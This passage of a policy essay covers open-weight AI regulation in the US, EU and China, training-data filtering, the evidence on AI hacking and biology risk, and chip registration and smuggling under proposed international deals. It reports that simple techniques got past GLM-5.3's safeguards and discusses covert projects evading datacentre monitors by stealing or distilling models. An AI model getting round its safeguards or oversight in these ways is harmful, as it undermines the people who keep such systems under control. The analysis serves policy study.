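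American policy in 2026 has also treated closed models more strictly than open ones. The June directive to Anthropic concerned access to hosted models, whose weights never left the company. In August, Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that open-weight models from US companies were exempt from the government's voluntary safety review of new frontier models. If irreversibility were the main concern, the government would have looked hardest at open-weight models, which it can't withdraw later. Competition with China is a likely reason it didn't. Hedlin argues that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority, or it will leave the field to Chinese ones.

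A stricter American rule would also face a constitutional challenge. It is unclear whether weights count as speech, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way. The classic example of such protections is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court held that a state could review films before release only if the censor decided quickly, went to court promptly to defend a ban, and carried the burden of proof there. An AI regulator might struggle to decide quickly, since testing thoroughly whether a model can be retrained for harmful uses can take weeks.

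The European Union regulates open models more directly. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Developers of open models below that threshold are exempt from much of the documentation required for closed models. Above it, they lose the exemption and must test the model with simulated attacks, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold. Prompt notice matters for open models, according to the Act's preamble, because developers may find it harder to comply after release.

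The EU AI Act does not forbid developers from publishing model weights, but the Commission can demand that they restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For an open model, a recall would reach only the copies that the developer or a cooperative hosting site still controls. The Act in effect requires developers to test models before release, with penalties if they don't, and its effectiveness depends mostly on developers doing that work before they publish.

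In October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export limits on 40 technologies, including 23 in AI, in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). The public had until 15 November to comment, but companies had to start registering covered exports at once. The draft would ban some exports and require a licence for others. According to Xie and Huang of Xinhua, in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), the banned technologies include the use of AI to generate and mutate malicious code, while AI-assisted searching for software flaws would need a licence.

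The draft restricts open models only lightly. Technology already in the public domain is exempt, and companies that want to open-source restricted technology would get a nearly automatic licence. Foreigners could still use restricted models through an API, app or website, but installing them on servers abroad would count as an export. On 22 October a social-media account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

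China's commerce ministry presents the measures partly as safety policy. Its spokesperson, in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), warned of hostile groups acquiring the technology and spoke of keeping AI under human control. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the measures as a way to keep tools that matter in the competition with Washington. Both motives are plausible. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) argued in August that Beijing wanted both openness and control and hadn't decided how to balance them. The October draft leans towards openness, but it also gives the government a registration system it could later use to refuse releases. It is unclear whether the ban on malicious-code technology would cover a general-purpose model that is good enough at hacking.

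### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can also try to publish a model that has never learned the dangerous material. Safety training added afterwards mostly suppresses dangerous knowledge without removing it, so an attacker only has to undo the suppression. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) tried to make such training more durable by simulating attacks during training so that the model would learn to withstand them. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) then showed that small changes to an attack could break defences of this type.

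In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without material relevant to biological threats. They found that material by searching for suspicious keywords and, in some versions, having a small language model judge the documents the search turned up. The filtering used less than 1 percent as much compute as the training. The filtered models knew much less about biological threats than the others and did no worse on unrelated tests.

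The researchers then simulated an attack by retraining the filtered models on as many as 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, in up to 10,000 steps. The models substantially resisted the retraining. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few dozen steps, and filtering outperformed the best of them by more than a factor of ten.

This is the best result so far for an open-weight safeguard, but the attack was small. By the six-FLOP rule, it took about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, which 16 undeclared H100s could supply in under half an hour. A government laboratory could continue an attack for months. For a small group, the harder part would probably be collecting hundreds of millions of tokens of the right text. O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could still use dangerous material if it appeared in the question or came from a web search.

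### Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot tried something similar on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model near the frontier. It removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training because it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models can do, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained with that material and 33.3 percent for the previous model, K3.

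The cuts cancelled about a sixth of K3.1 Pro's improvement over K3 in hacking, and the released model is still more than twice as good at it as K3. If the aim was to keep strong hacking ability out of public hands, the cuts failed. They look better when judged by marginal risk, because they moved K3.1 Pro from above to below DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7 percent on the same test. The cuts also left the model good at ordinary programming. Moonshot reports that it scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 percent.

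Hacking is probably harder to filter than biology. Much of what a model needs to know about pathogens is in specialised documents, but finding and exploiting a software flaw draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to increase. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* (2026) describes the model as K3 with a great deal of extra post-training, so the cuts presumably affected only that later stage. Anything K3 had already learned about cyberattacks would still be in the weights, and a user might be able to recover the lost skill with fairly little retraining. The 81 percent score is for the model as released, without any such retraining.

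The same history suggests that the danger from public weights can grow after release. K3 was an open-weight model, and post-training took it from 33.3 to 90.5 percent. Moonshot used its own data and a lot of compute, but another organisation with similar resources could have started from the same public weights. The MIRI agreement's lower cap on retraining is meant to limit upgrades like this.

### Where limits leak

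A country that restricts its own developers doesn't stop foreign ones from publishing weights. Hedlin lists four of the leading open-weight models of September 2026, and all of them are Chinese. In July the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability. If that gap holds, an American ban on publishing weights would barely change what the public can download, since Chinese developers would soon publish something equivalent. A joint US-Chinese limit would restrict it much more, though a developer in a third country could still catch up eventually.

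Even under a worldwide ban on releasing model weights, a thief could steal and publish them. RAND, an American research institute, has defined five levels of security for model weights. A company at the third level could probably stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, and the fifth is meant to withstand the most capable governments. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third level. A ban also makes theft more rewarding, because people can no longer get the weights legally. Any package that forbids publication therefore needs strong security at every site that stores the weights.

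Of the ways a model's capabilities can spread despite limits on releasing its weights, distillation is the hardest to prevent. A developer trains one model on the outputs of another, which requires ordinary access to the stronger model but not its weights. DeepSeek demonstrated the method in January 2025 with its own model R1, using about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, to improve six smaller open models. The smaller models gained much of R1's skill at mathematics and programming but didn't match it overall. Companies that sell access can look for customers who send suspicious numbers of questions, and can hide a model's written reasoning, but they still have to show customers the answers they pay for.

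Training limits may not catch this either. If those 800,000 examples averaged 5,000 tokens each, one pass over them with a 70-billion-weight model would take about 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP. That is below the MIRI agreement's Monitored Threshold, so inspectors would never see the training data. The agreement relies instead on there being no new frontier models to copy. Copying is a greater risk under Plan A, because people all over the world would be using its newest models. Its regulators would have to recognise copying from the pattern of questions, even when someone spreads them over thousands of accounts.

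## What closing model weights costs and what it protects against

A limit on releasing weights can be worth having even if some weights still get out, provided it does little harm or the delay it causes is valuable. Researchers have partly measured both by estimating how much money open models save and how many months they trail closed ones. Nobody has a similar measure of how a ban would affect privacy or how widely power is spread, which many opponents care about more than the money.

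### Cheaper access and competition

Anyone may host an open-weight model, so competition among hosting companies pushes the price close to the cost of running the chips. Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue estimated the value of this competition using 2025 data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. Closed models had about 80 percent of the usage and 96 percent of the revenue, according to ITPro's *Open source AI models are cheaper than closed source competitors*, so they earned about six times as much per token as open ones. Open models reached about 90 percent of closed models' performance at release and cost 87 percent less to run, MIT Sloan reports. Nagle and Yue calculated that optimally shifting demand from closed to open models would cut average spending by more than 70 percent, or about $25 billion a year worldwide.

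The $25 billion measures savings that customers passed up, so it is a poor estimate of what a ban would cost. A ban would take away the savings customers already make and the chance to save more. Some customers have since switched to open models. Open models now handle 69 percent of the OpenRouter traffic classified in Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, though switching models is unusually easy for developers who use OpenRouter. The discount is also smaller among the strongest models. In September 2026, the best open model cost 60 percent as much as the leading closed model, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

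Both the MIRI agreement and Plan A would let people keep using existing models, so customers would lose little at first and more as those models aged. The loss would mostly affect routine work. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes a market in which closed models keep making new tasks possible, and the cost of those tasks drops sharply once an open model can do them. Competition among companies that build on models would also weaken. A Brookings article argues that a closed developer will only make a few harnesses (the software that fits a model to a job such as programming), while anyone can make one for an open model.

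The supply of open models might shrink even without a ban. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) used data from the hosting site Hugging Face to estimate what developers gain from openness. The short-term benefits covered less than half of the costs, so developers must be publishing for longer-term reasons, and they could decide to stop.

### Research and national independence

Someone who uses a model through an API sees what it writes but not the activity inside it. Researchers who had the weights of 13 open models discovered that a single internal pattern controls refusal. The UK's AI Security Institute relies on open weights for some of its safety work, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Plan A would replace open weights with access inside monitored datacentres. That would allow many of the same experiments, but whoever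 ran the site could turn down a study that might embarrass them.

Releasing only a model's weights also leaves much about it undisclosed. Mozilla found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the full recipe for its training data, and Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) calls for fully open-source models for science.

For governments and firms outside the United States and China, the main benefit of open weights is that nobody can take a downloaded model away. Anthropic's customers abroad lost access to two models in June 2026 because of an American export directive. A foreign company with its own copy of an open model could have kept using it. Mozilla's examples of independence include speech models for te reo Māori, which no commercial firm has much reason to build, a phone app that diagnoses cassava disease offline, and a Swiss national model trained on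 public supercomputers. The first two are probably far from the frontier. A ban with a sensible threshold would not affect them, but a ban on publishing any new weights would stop them for almost no gain in safety.

### How far open models lag

If the leading developers keep their weights private, the public can't download a model with a new capability until someone else trains an equal model and publishes its weights. At present that takes a few months. For each major open model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index of ability. On 3 December the leading open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until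 a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

These figures give a rough idea of what a ban by one country would achieve. The public would have to wait for the best open model from outside the ban, so

delay = (lag of the best open model outside the ban) − (lag of the best one inside it),

or zero if the result is negative. An American ban gives 93 − 177, so it would delay nothing. A Chinese ban gives 177 − 93 = 84 days, assuming that no third country has a better model than Ergo. A joint ban would hold for longer, and if it also covered the training of such models, as the MIRI agreement does, the present lag would say little about how much longer.

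Other measurements show a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* combines many benchmarks into an index, and Barry uses a hacking-only version in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI ran 70 of its own hacking tasks and simulated attacks on company networks. *How far behind are open models?* separates benchmarks with public questions from those with secret ones.

| Measured by | Test | Lag of the best open models |
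|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

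Open models may look closer to closed ones on public benchmarks because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* adds that many of the closed models' recent gains don't seem to show up on public tests. Closed laboratories may also have stronger models that they haven't released. For these reasons, 93 days is probably near the low end.

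Extrapolating the trend is risky. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* predicted that open models would catch up on the same day that Raschka measured the 93-day gap.

### What counts as marginal risk

As an example of marginal risk, suppose criminals with existing tools would break into 30 of 100 companies, or 40 if they also had a new open model. The marginal harm is 10 break-ins, even if they use the model in all 40. A test score measures only what the model can do, so someone still has to estimate how many break-ins would happen without it.

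Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that a less capable open model can be more dangerous than the best closed one. Criminals could run GLM-5.2, an open model made by the Chinese company Z.ai, on private machines and use it to manage teams of hacking agents through every stage of a break-in, with no provider to notice. People often set the wrong baseline by comparing open and closed models as if criminals could use both freely.

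But Saxe notes that Anthropic has already documented people using AI for similar intrusions, including an espionage campaign. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) pointed out in June that, even without Mythos-class models, researchers could already find many of the software flaws those models were finding.

### Evidence on hacking

AISI's most realistic tests are simulated company networks that a model has to break into by itself. In April 2026, Anthropic's closed Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a test called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. By December, two closed OpenAI models had passed a much harder test on a network with no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). They succeeded in every completed run, while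 the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra starting access.

A week later AISI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model, did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new networks with stronger security than earlier ones. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap between open and closed models has broadly held while freely available models have become more capable. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that Kimi refused none of the tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42. Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from this model's training data. If the lag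 of four to seven months continues, an open model that can beat Zero Energy should appear in the first half of 2027.

The strongest evidence of a practical gain for attackers comes from the web browser Firefox. Its maker, Mozilla, publishes security fixes in the source code before the update reaches users, so an attacker can read a fix and work out the flaw. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had the open model GLM-5.3 do this for six recent releases. It built working attacks for about $1,000 each. Users could have lost passwords and private files just by loading a malicious page. A skilled person can also attack this way, so the marginal harm is that such attacks have become cheap and easy.

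Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The extra time doesn't seem to have helped much. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues got past the safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts with simple techniques that never worked on protected Claude models (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI also met little resistance from the open models it tested in July.

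Defenders use open-weight models too. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter that Microsoft (2026) also published, accepts that open weights carry risks but argues that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. Both companies profit when more people run open models. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that Z.ai makes a similar case for small security teams and volunteer programmers. Anthropic instead gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Such a programme gives strong tools to defenders without giving attackers the same tools, but it reaches only the defenders the company selects.

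Delaying the release of model weights by even a few months helps protect against hacking, because defenders can use the closed models to find and fix software flaws first. The case for a permanent ban is weaker, because an old model's attacks work less often as software improves, and small teams lose more the longer they go without the model.

### Evidence on biology

According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models first matched PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology in 2024 and now beat them by up to 60 percent. They are also better than the experts at writing laboratory protocols and working out why experiments fail. Open models catch up within a year on every measure in the table, so people can probably already download this level of knowledge. A ban on open weights would not remove it and could only hold back later abilities, such as guiding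 a beginner through an entire project.

The marginal risk is harder to estimate for pathogens than for hacking. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practice as well as knowledge, and no laboratory can ethically test whether a model helps someone cause an epidemic. The harm could also be far worse. A software company can issue a fix within days, but vaccines and better ventilation take months or years, so a few months' warning would help society much less. If tests showed that a model could get a novice most of the way to making a dangerous pathogen, that would be a good reason to withhold its weights indefinitely, even if the chance of an attack were quite low. *Beyond the Binary* takes a compatible position on AI in general, favouring openness where people can manage the risks, together with spending on society's resilience.

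### The privacy objection to Plan A

Plan A would ban new open weights and run nearly all AI in datacentres where governments can tap the cables. One critic argued that this would let governments read almost everything, because under the plan's assumptions nearly every business and political campaign would depend on AI. Under the plan, some services would keep no record of what users type. But according to the critic, this protection would cover at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, another 100 million would have weaker protection, and up to 100 billion could have none.

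The protected share would be about a millionth of the total, which might cover private conversation with a modest model but not the work of an economy. At a tenth of its top speed, one H100 can produce roughly one 500-token answer a second from a model with 100 billion weights. So 100,000 of them could give 8.6 billion answers a day, enough for everyone on Earth to ask one private question. If AI agents each processed a million tokens per job, the same chips could handle only about 4 million jobs a day.

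Defenders of the plan answered that the US government could already, in theory, read conversations with closed models and with open models on large rented servers, so only people who run a model on their own machines would lose privacy, and few do. The critic replied that open weights also let medium-sized companies use their own servers and customers pick a host that specialises in privacy. Such services may protect even people who don't use them, as strong encryption does. When many ordinary people use encryption, a government can't treat it as a sign of guilt, and anyone who comes under threat can switch to it.

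The comparison with private messaging is more convincing in its second half, that a way out has value even for people who haven't needed it yet. The argument about suspicion is weaker because it requires a large number of users, which private AI may not have. Private use of AI is also more dangerous to others than private messaging, since Saxe expects criminals to exploit it. Any rule on weights that lets dissidents run an unmonitored model would also let ransomware gangs run one.

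Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, replied that Plan A would still work acceptably without the ban on open weights and with a much larger share of services that keep no records. Another participant objected that terrorists would then engineer pandemics. One of the plan's authors agreed that this would probably happen eventually, but suggested that defences built in the early 2030s might prevent the worst outcomes.

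Kokotajlo's concession is easier to accept for the plan's early years than for its later ones. By the mid-2030s the plan relies on guarded datacentres to contain expert-level models that might be misaligned. If companies published the weights, copies would exist outside those sites, and a covert project could download the models and use them for expert-level AI research from the start.

Others thought the point was moot because governments would probably restrict open weights with or without Plan A. The critic also gave open models a low chance of surviving through an intelligence explosion, but saw no reason to stop opposing a ban. So far, governments have been more permissive than these predictions suggest. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. China's draft export rules make open release easy. A serious attack could change that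 quickly. Even if a ban is likely, it doesn't follow that a plan should recommend one.

### Whether transparency and competition could replace open weights

Plan A says that the ban matters less because all AI research would be public. People value open-source software largely because they can check it for hidden tricks, and a model's training code is much easier to read than its weights. One reader replied that most existing techniques for examining a model need the weights. Another pointed out that when developers train a model by rewarding its successes, the code and data may not show what it has learned to do in new situations. Under the plan, most of the training data would also stay in a sealed database that only AI systems could search in full. Even so, public code combined with experiments inside the datacentres would probably reveal more about developers' conduct than today's open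 releases do.

Companies that caught up by reading the published research would have models of similar ability, so they might compete on privacy. European governments would want AI they could trust with state secrets, and might audit one another's datacentres to make sure of that. The critic doubted that these governments would extend this protection to foreigners, or that China, the United States and the European Union care enough about privacy to compete over it.

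Neither substitute would let people use AI without anyone's permission. If Washington and Beijing both wanted some group cut off, every licensed provider would have to comply, even if there were twenty of them. Transparency might expose the abuse, but people would still need courts or elections to stop it. Another objection was that any plan for spreading power has a similar version in which the governments running it keep the power for themselves, and that they would always prefer that version. This is too strong as a general rule, since governments sometimes accept limits that rivals or voters can enforce. But it is a fair worry about the privacy promises, which governments could drop without affecting the rest of the deal.

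Open weights are a weaker check on power than their supporters often suggest, because people also need chips to run the models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is slightly too large for the memory of 16 H100s, the most that the MIRI agreement lets anyone own undeclared. Sixteen H200s, which are about as fast but have more memory, would be enough. A university or a large newspaper could afford them, but a household couldn't. Individuals could still run useful models, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer matched the frontier within a year. But a government with a million chips could run tens of thousands of copies of K3 for every one that the newspaper ran.

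Open weights protect people's ability to get private advice from a model that nobody can alter or withdraw, and a somewhat older model can provide this. Regulators could allow developers to publish a model's weights a year or two after its first release, if tests by then showed little added biological risk and defenders had fixed the flaws it could exploit. Neither Plan A nor the MIRI agreement includes such a rule. It would suit Plan A better than the MIRI agreement, because Plan A expects new models every year.

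## Finding and registering AI chips

Inspectors can't enforce a training cap on chips they don't know exist, so every package needs a list of the world's AI chips, with their owners and locations. Nobody has such a list. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that its public database of AI clusters covered only 10 to 20 percent of their total computing power in early 2025. Coverage was 43 percent for Meta but about 2 percent for the chips that Nvidia designed for sale in China. To compile a full list, a regime would need records that companies and governments now keep private.

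### Building the list

New chips are easier to track than existing ones because only TSMC and a few other firms, such as Intel and China's SMIC, can make them. Under Plan A, the US and Chinese governments would require these firms to ship only to licensed customers, and both would send auditors to monitor them. *Introducing Plan A* points out that American export controls already do something similar, so the deal would tighten the rules and let China share in the auditing.

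Chips already in use are harder to find and register. Nvidia knows who first bought each chip, but that buyer may be a distributor or server maker that resells it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, suggested that the US Commerce Department require a notice whenever anyone exports or re-exports a controlled chip or transfers its ownership. Nvidia's records also leave out chips that other companies design for themselves, such as Google's, though the chip factories' records would include them.

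Software can help confirm where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. CNAS wanted chip designers to add location checks so that owners could prove their chips were not in China.

Inspectors can find the largest sites from satellite images and power use, without paperwork. In the commentary on its agreement, MIRI says that intelligence agencies can probably locate datacentres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. MIRI is unsure about sites with 1,000 and expects real difficulty finding those with fewer than 100, which draw less power than a typical supermarket.

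Each government would then declare its sites and the chips in them, and the other would compare the declaration with everything it had learned elsewhere. For each country, the comparison comes down to a sum:

unexplained chips = made + imported − exported − declared − shown to be destroyed.

Nuclear inspectors also compare records of uranium and plutonium with physical counts, and call the difference "material unaccounted for". This method has already been tried on a small scale with AI chips. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 doesn't establish where the missing chips went or whether Megaspeed broke any law.

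The sum also needs very accurate inputs. To confirm that they have found 98.5 percent of all chips, inspectors must know how many exist to within 1.5 percent, because a larger error in the production figures would exceed the hidden stock they are looking for.

### Gathering chips into declared facilities

The MIRI agreement would require clusters above 16 H100-equivalents to be housed in declared facilities, so some chips would also have to move. Large datacentres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to send their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers do. A university department with 40 H100s, for example, might no longer be able to house them on site, but it would still have the use of them.

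MIRI wants chips kept in known buildings because current chips have no secure way to report what they are used for. It relies on an estimate that developing a reporting mechanism robust enough to resist a hostile government would take two to five years. Once that mechanism exists and manufacturers have replaced or modified the old chips, inspectors might be able to monitor chips wherever they are.

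Finding the large sites could take days or weeks. Moving the smaller clusters would take longer, since it might require building space for them first. The commentary describes an optional timetable in which countries declare sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days, those with more than 10,000 in the following 30 days, and smaller ones later. Staggering the deadlines would give inspectors time to improve, but it would also give a dishonest government more time to prepare. MIRI cites the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty as a precedent for matching rules to what inspectors can detect. That treaty allowed nuclear tests underground, where they were hard to detect.

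For smaller owners, governments would only make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent and to notice anyone assembling a cluster above the limit. MIRI considered registering every such chip but decided against it, because it expects few chips to remain unaccounted for once governments have catalogued the clusters. It also counts on whistleblowers. The agreement's technical body could lower the limit, perhaps to eight H100-equivalents.

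This is generous to small owners today, but the limit is based on performance, and chips keep getting faster. A standard server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, the generation after the H100, already exceeds it. If chip speed doubled every two years, a single chip would pass the limit in about 2031. Governments would then have to choose between regulating small businesses and hobbyists and letting the undeclared clusters become more powerful.

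Gaming hardware poses a similar problem for Plan A, which would leave consumer graphics cards alone at first. If production were on course to roughly double, governments might cap it or require manufacturers to redesign the cards so that they couldn't train AI. Critics doubt that a redesign could work, since graphics and AI both depend on multiplying large grids of numbers. Defenders reply that specialised AI chips are so much better at this multiplication that a regulator would need only a rough threshold to tell them from graphics cards.

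A rough threshold for what counts as an AI chip is enough while AI chips differ widely from other chips, but companies design products to fall just under legal limits. Nvidia developed the H20 to comply with American export rules, and China imported H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s before the US government required a licence in April 2025.

### The estimate that 98.5 percent can be found

The AI Futures Project's 98.5 percent figure applies to chips that already exist when the deal begins. Most are in datacentres too large to hide, and inspectors would trace the rest through customer records from Nvidia, TSMC and similar companies.

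Epoch AI says that 660,000 H100-equivalents were roughly 3 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a stock of about 22 million. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a similar figure of 20 million sold since 2022. The missing share of the larger figure is

0.015 × 22,000,000 = 330,000 H100-equivalents.

That is about half of what xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time. At half their top speed, these chips would reach the MIRI agreement's cap of 10^24 FLOP in less than two hours.

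By the time of any deal, 1.5 percent of the world's AI chips will be a larger number than it is today. The Plan A scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, which would require the stock to slightly more than double each year. On that path, there are about 46 million now, and 1.5 percent of the stock would grow from 690,000 to 3 million by the start of 2029.

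The AI Futures Project explains its reasoning in a supplement, "Covert AI Projects", which assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that both China and the United States carry out their plans competently. A passage quoted in the discussion of Larsen (2026), *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, gives an 80 percent confidence range of 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute for the amount diverted. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or about 0.75 percent of the stock in 2029. Alexander's figure of 1.5 percent is slightly above the top of that range.

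These estimates describe what China could acquire without the United States getting "unambiguous evidence of violation". American officials might well have suspicions before they had such evidence, but the estimates don't cover whether they would act on those suspicions.

### Why a hidden project would be slow

The estimate that a covert project on the missing chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion depends mostly on how much a shortage of compute slows AI research. Larsen, one of Plan A's authors, gives the team's best guess that a tenfold reduction in compute makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8 times. If the same relationship holds for larger reductions, then

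slowdown = 6^(log₁₀ r),

where r is the number of times less compute the hidden project has. Another of the plan's authors has said that r would be about 30, compared with what the leading companies had before the deal. That gives a slowdown of about 14 times. An explosion that would have taken the companies one year would take the hidden project 14.

The one-year explosion would take about six years with the low figure of 3.5, which gives a slowdown of about six times, and more than twenty years with the high figure of 8. Doubling the hidden stock would cut the time by about 40 percent. Larsen says that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain quite unsure. Most of the uncertainty about the slowdown comes from not knowing how fast AI software is improving now.

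The model also assumes that the project can't use the expert-level AI systems that Plan A makes available to everyone. Monitors in the legal datacentres are supposed to notice anyone using these systems for forbidden research. If the project stole an AI system's weights, or trained its own system on the outputs of a legal one, it could start much further ahead. Larsen lists both dangers among the topics that need more study.

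Overall, the plan estimates a roughly 10 percent chance that a covert project reaches top-expert AI undetected before 2040, and a roughly 50 percent chance that the deal dissolves or badly weakens in that time. It also predicts that by 2040, reliable lie detectors and other new ways of checking will exist and would expose any remaining covert project.

They conclude that cheating wouldn't be worth it with a 10 percent chance of success. One reader objected that China might sign the deal and cheat anyway, because the deal would slow the American companies even if the covert project failed. The objection is reasonable, though it ignores what China would lose if someone discovered the project. A 10 percent chance of success is a poor deterrent unless discovery is likely and would seriously harm China.

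### What smuggling suggests

The US government has been trying to keep advanced chips out of China since October 2022, and its record is the best available test of these estimates. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He also said Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang had not previously acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips were being smuggled to China.

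Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledged chip smuggling at a Senate hearing and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but it and the Justice Department are still investigating. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that some attempts to inspect shipments were refused. If the world's largest AI chip designer can't determine what happened to its own products, customer records may be a weaker tool than Plan A supposes.

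Huang gave no total, but Epoch AI estimated in April that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combined the results of two methods. The first started with cases alleged in indictments and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced that figure to allow for false allegations, then raised it on the assumption that the authorities and journalists detect about a quarter of smuggling. The second method multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells.

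Earlier estimates by other researchers were lower but within the same range. They provide only weak confirmation because the researchers borrowed parts of one another's models. The largest uncertainty is the detection rate, which Epoch AI thinks could be from 10 to 80 percent.

The central estimate is 3 percent of the world's stock, twice the share that inspectors are expected to miss under Plan A. The low end is 1.3 percent. By the central estimate, one government acting alone has so far fallen short of the 98.5 percent target.

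The United States currently tries to stop smuggling without any help from China, where selling these chips is legal. Under Plan A, American inspectors could see Chinese records and visit Chinese sites, and both governments would have auditors in the factories. Many smuggled chips are also easy to find in China because dealers advertise them. Wall Street Journal reporters found more than 70 distributors in online marketplaces. Running a secret project for ten years would be much harder than hiding chips from customs officers during a delivery.

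The 660,000 chips already smuggled will also matter less as the total stock grows. If the stock reaches 200 million in 2029, they will be only 0.3 percent of it. But if smugglers kept taking 3 percent of all chips, they would have 6 million by then, four times the AI Futures Project's median.

Inspectors would also depend on help from the government they were checking. Chinese officials could use their own records to find the smuggled chips and then leave them off the declaration. American records would trace those chips only as far as a buyer in a third country. The estimate of 98.5 percent is believable if inspectors get full access and both countries stop the illegal trade well before the deal. A safer guess seems to be 95 to 97 percent, based on the evidence from 2022 to 2025 alone.

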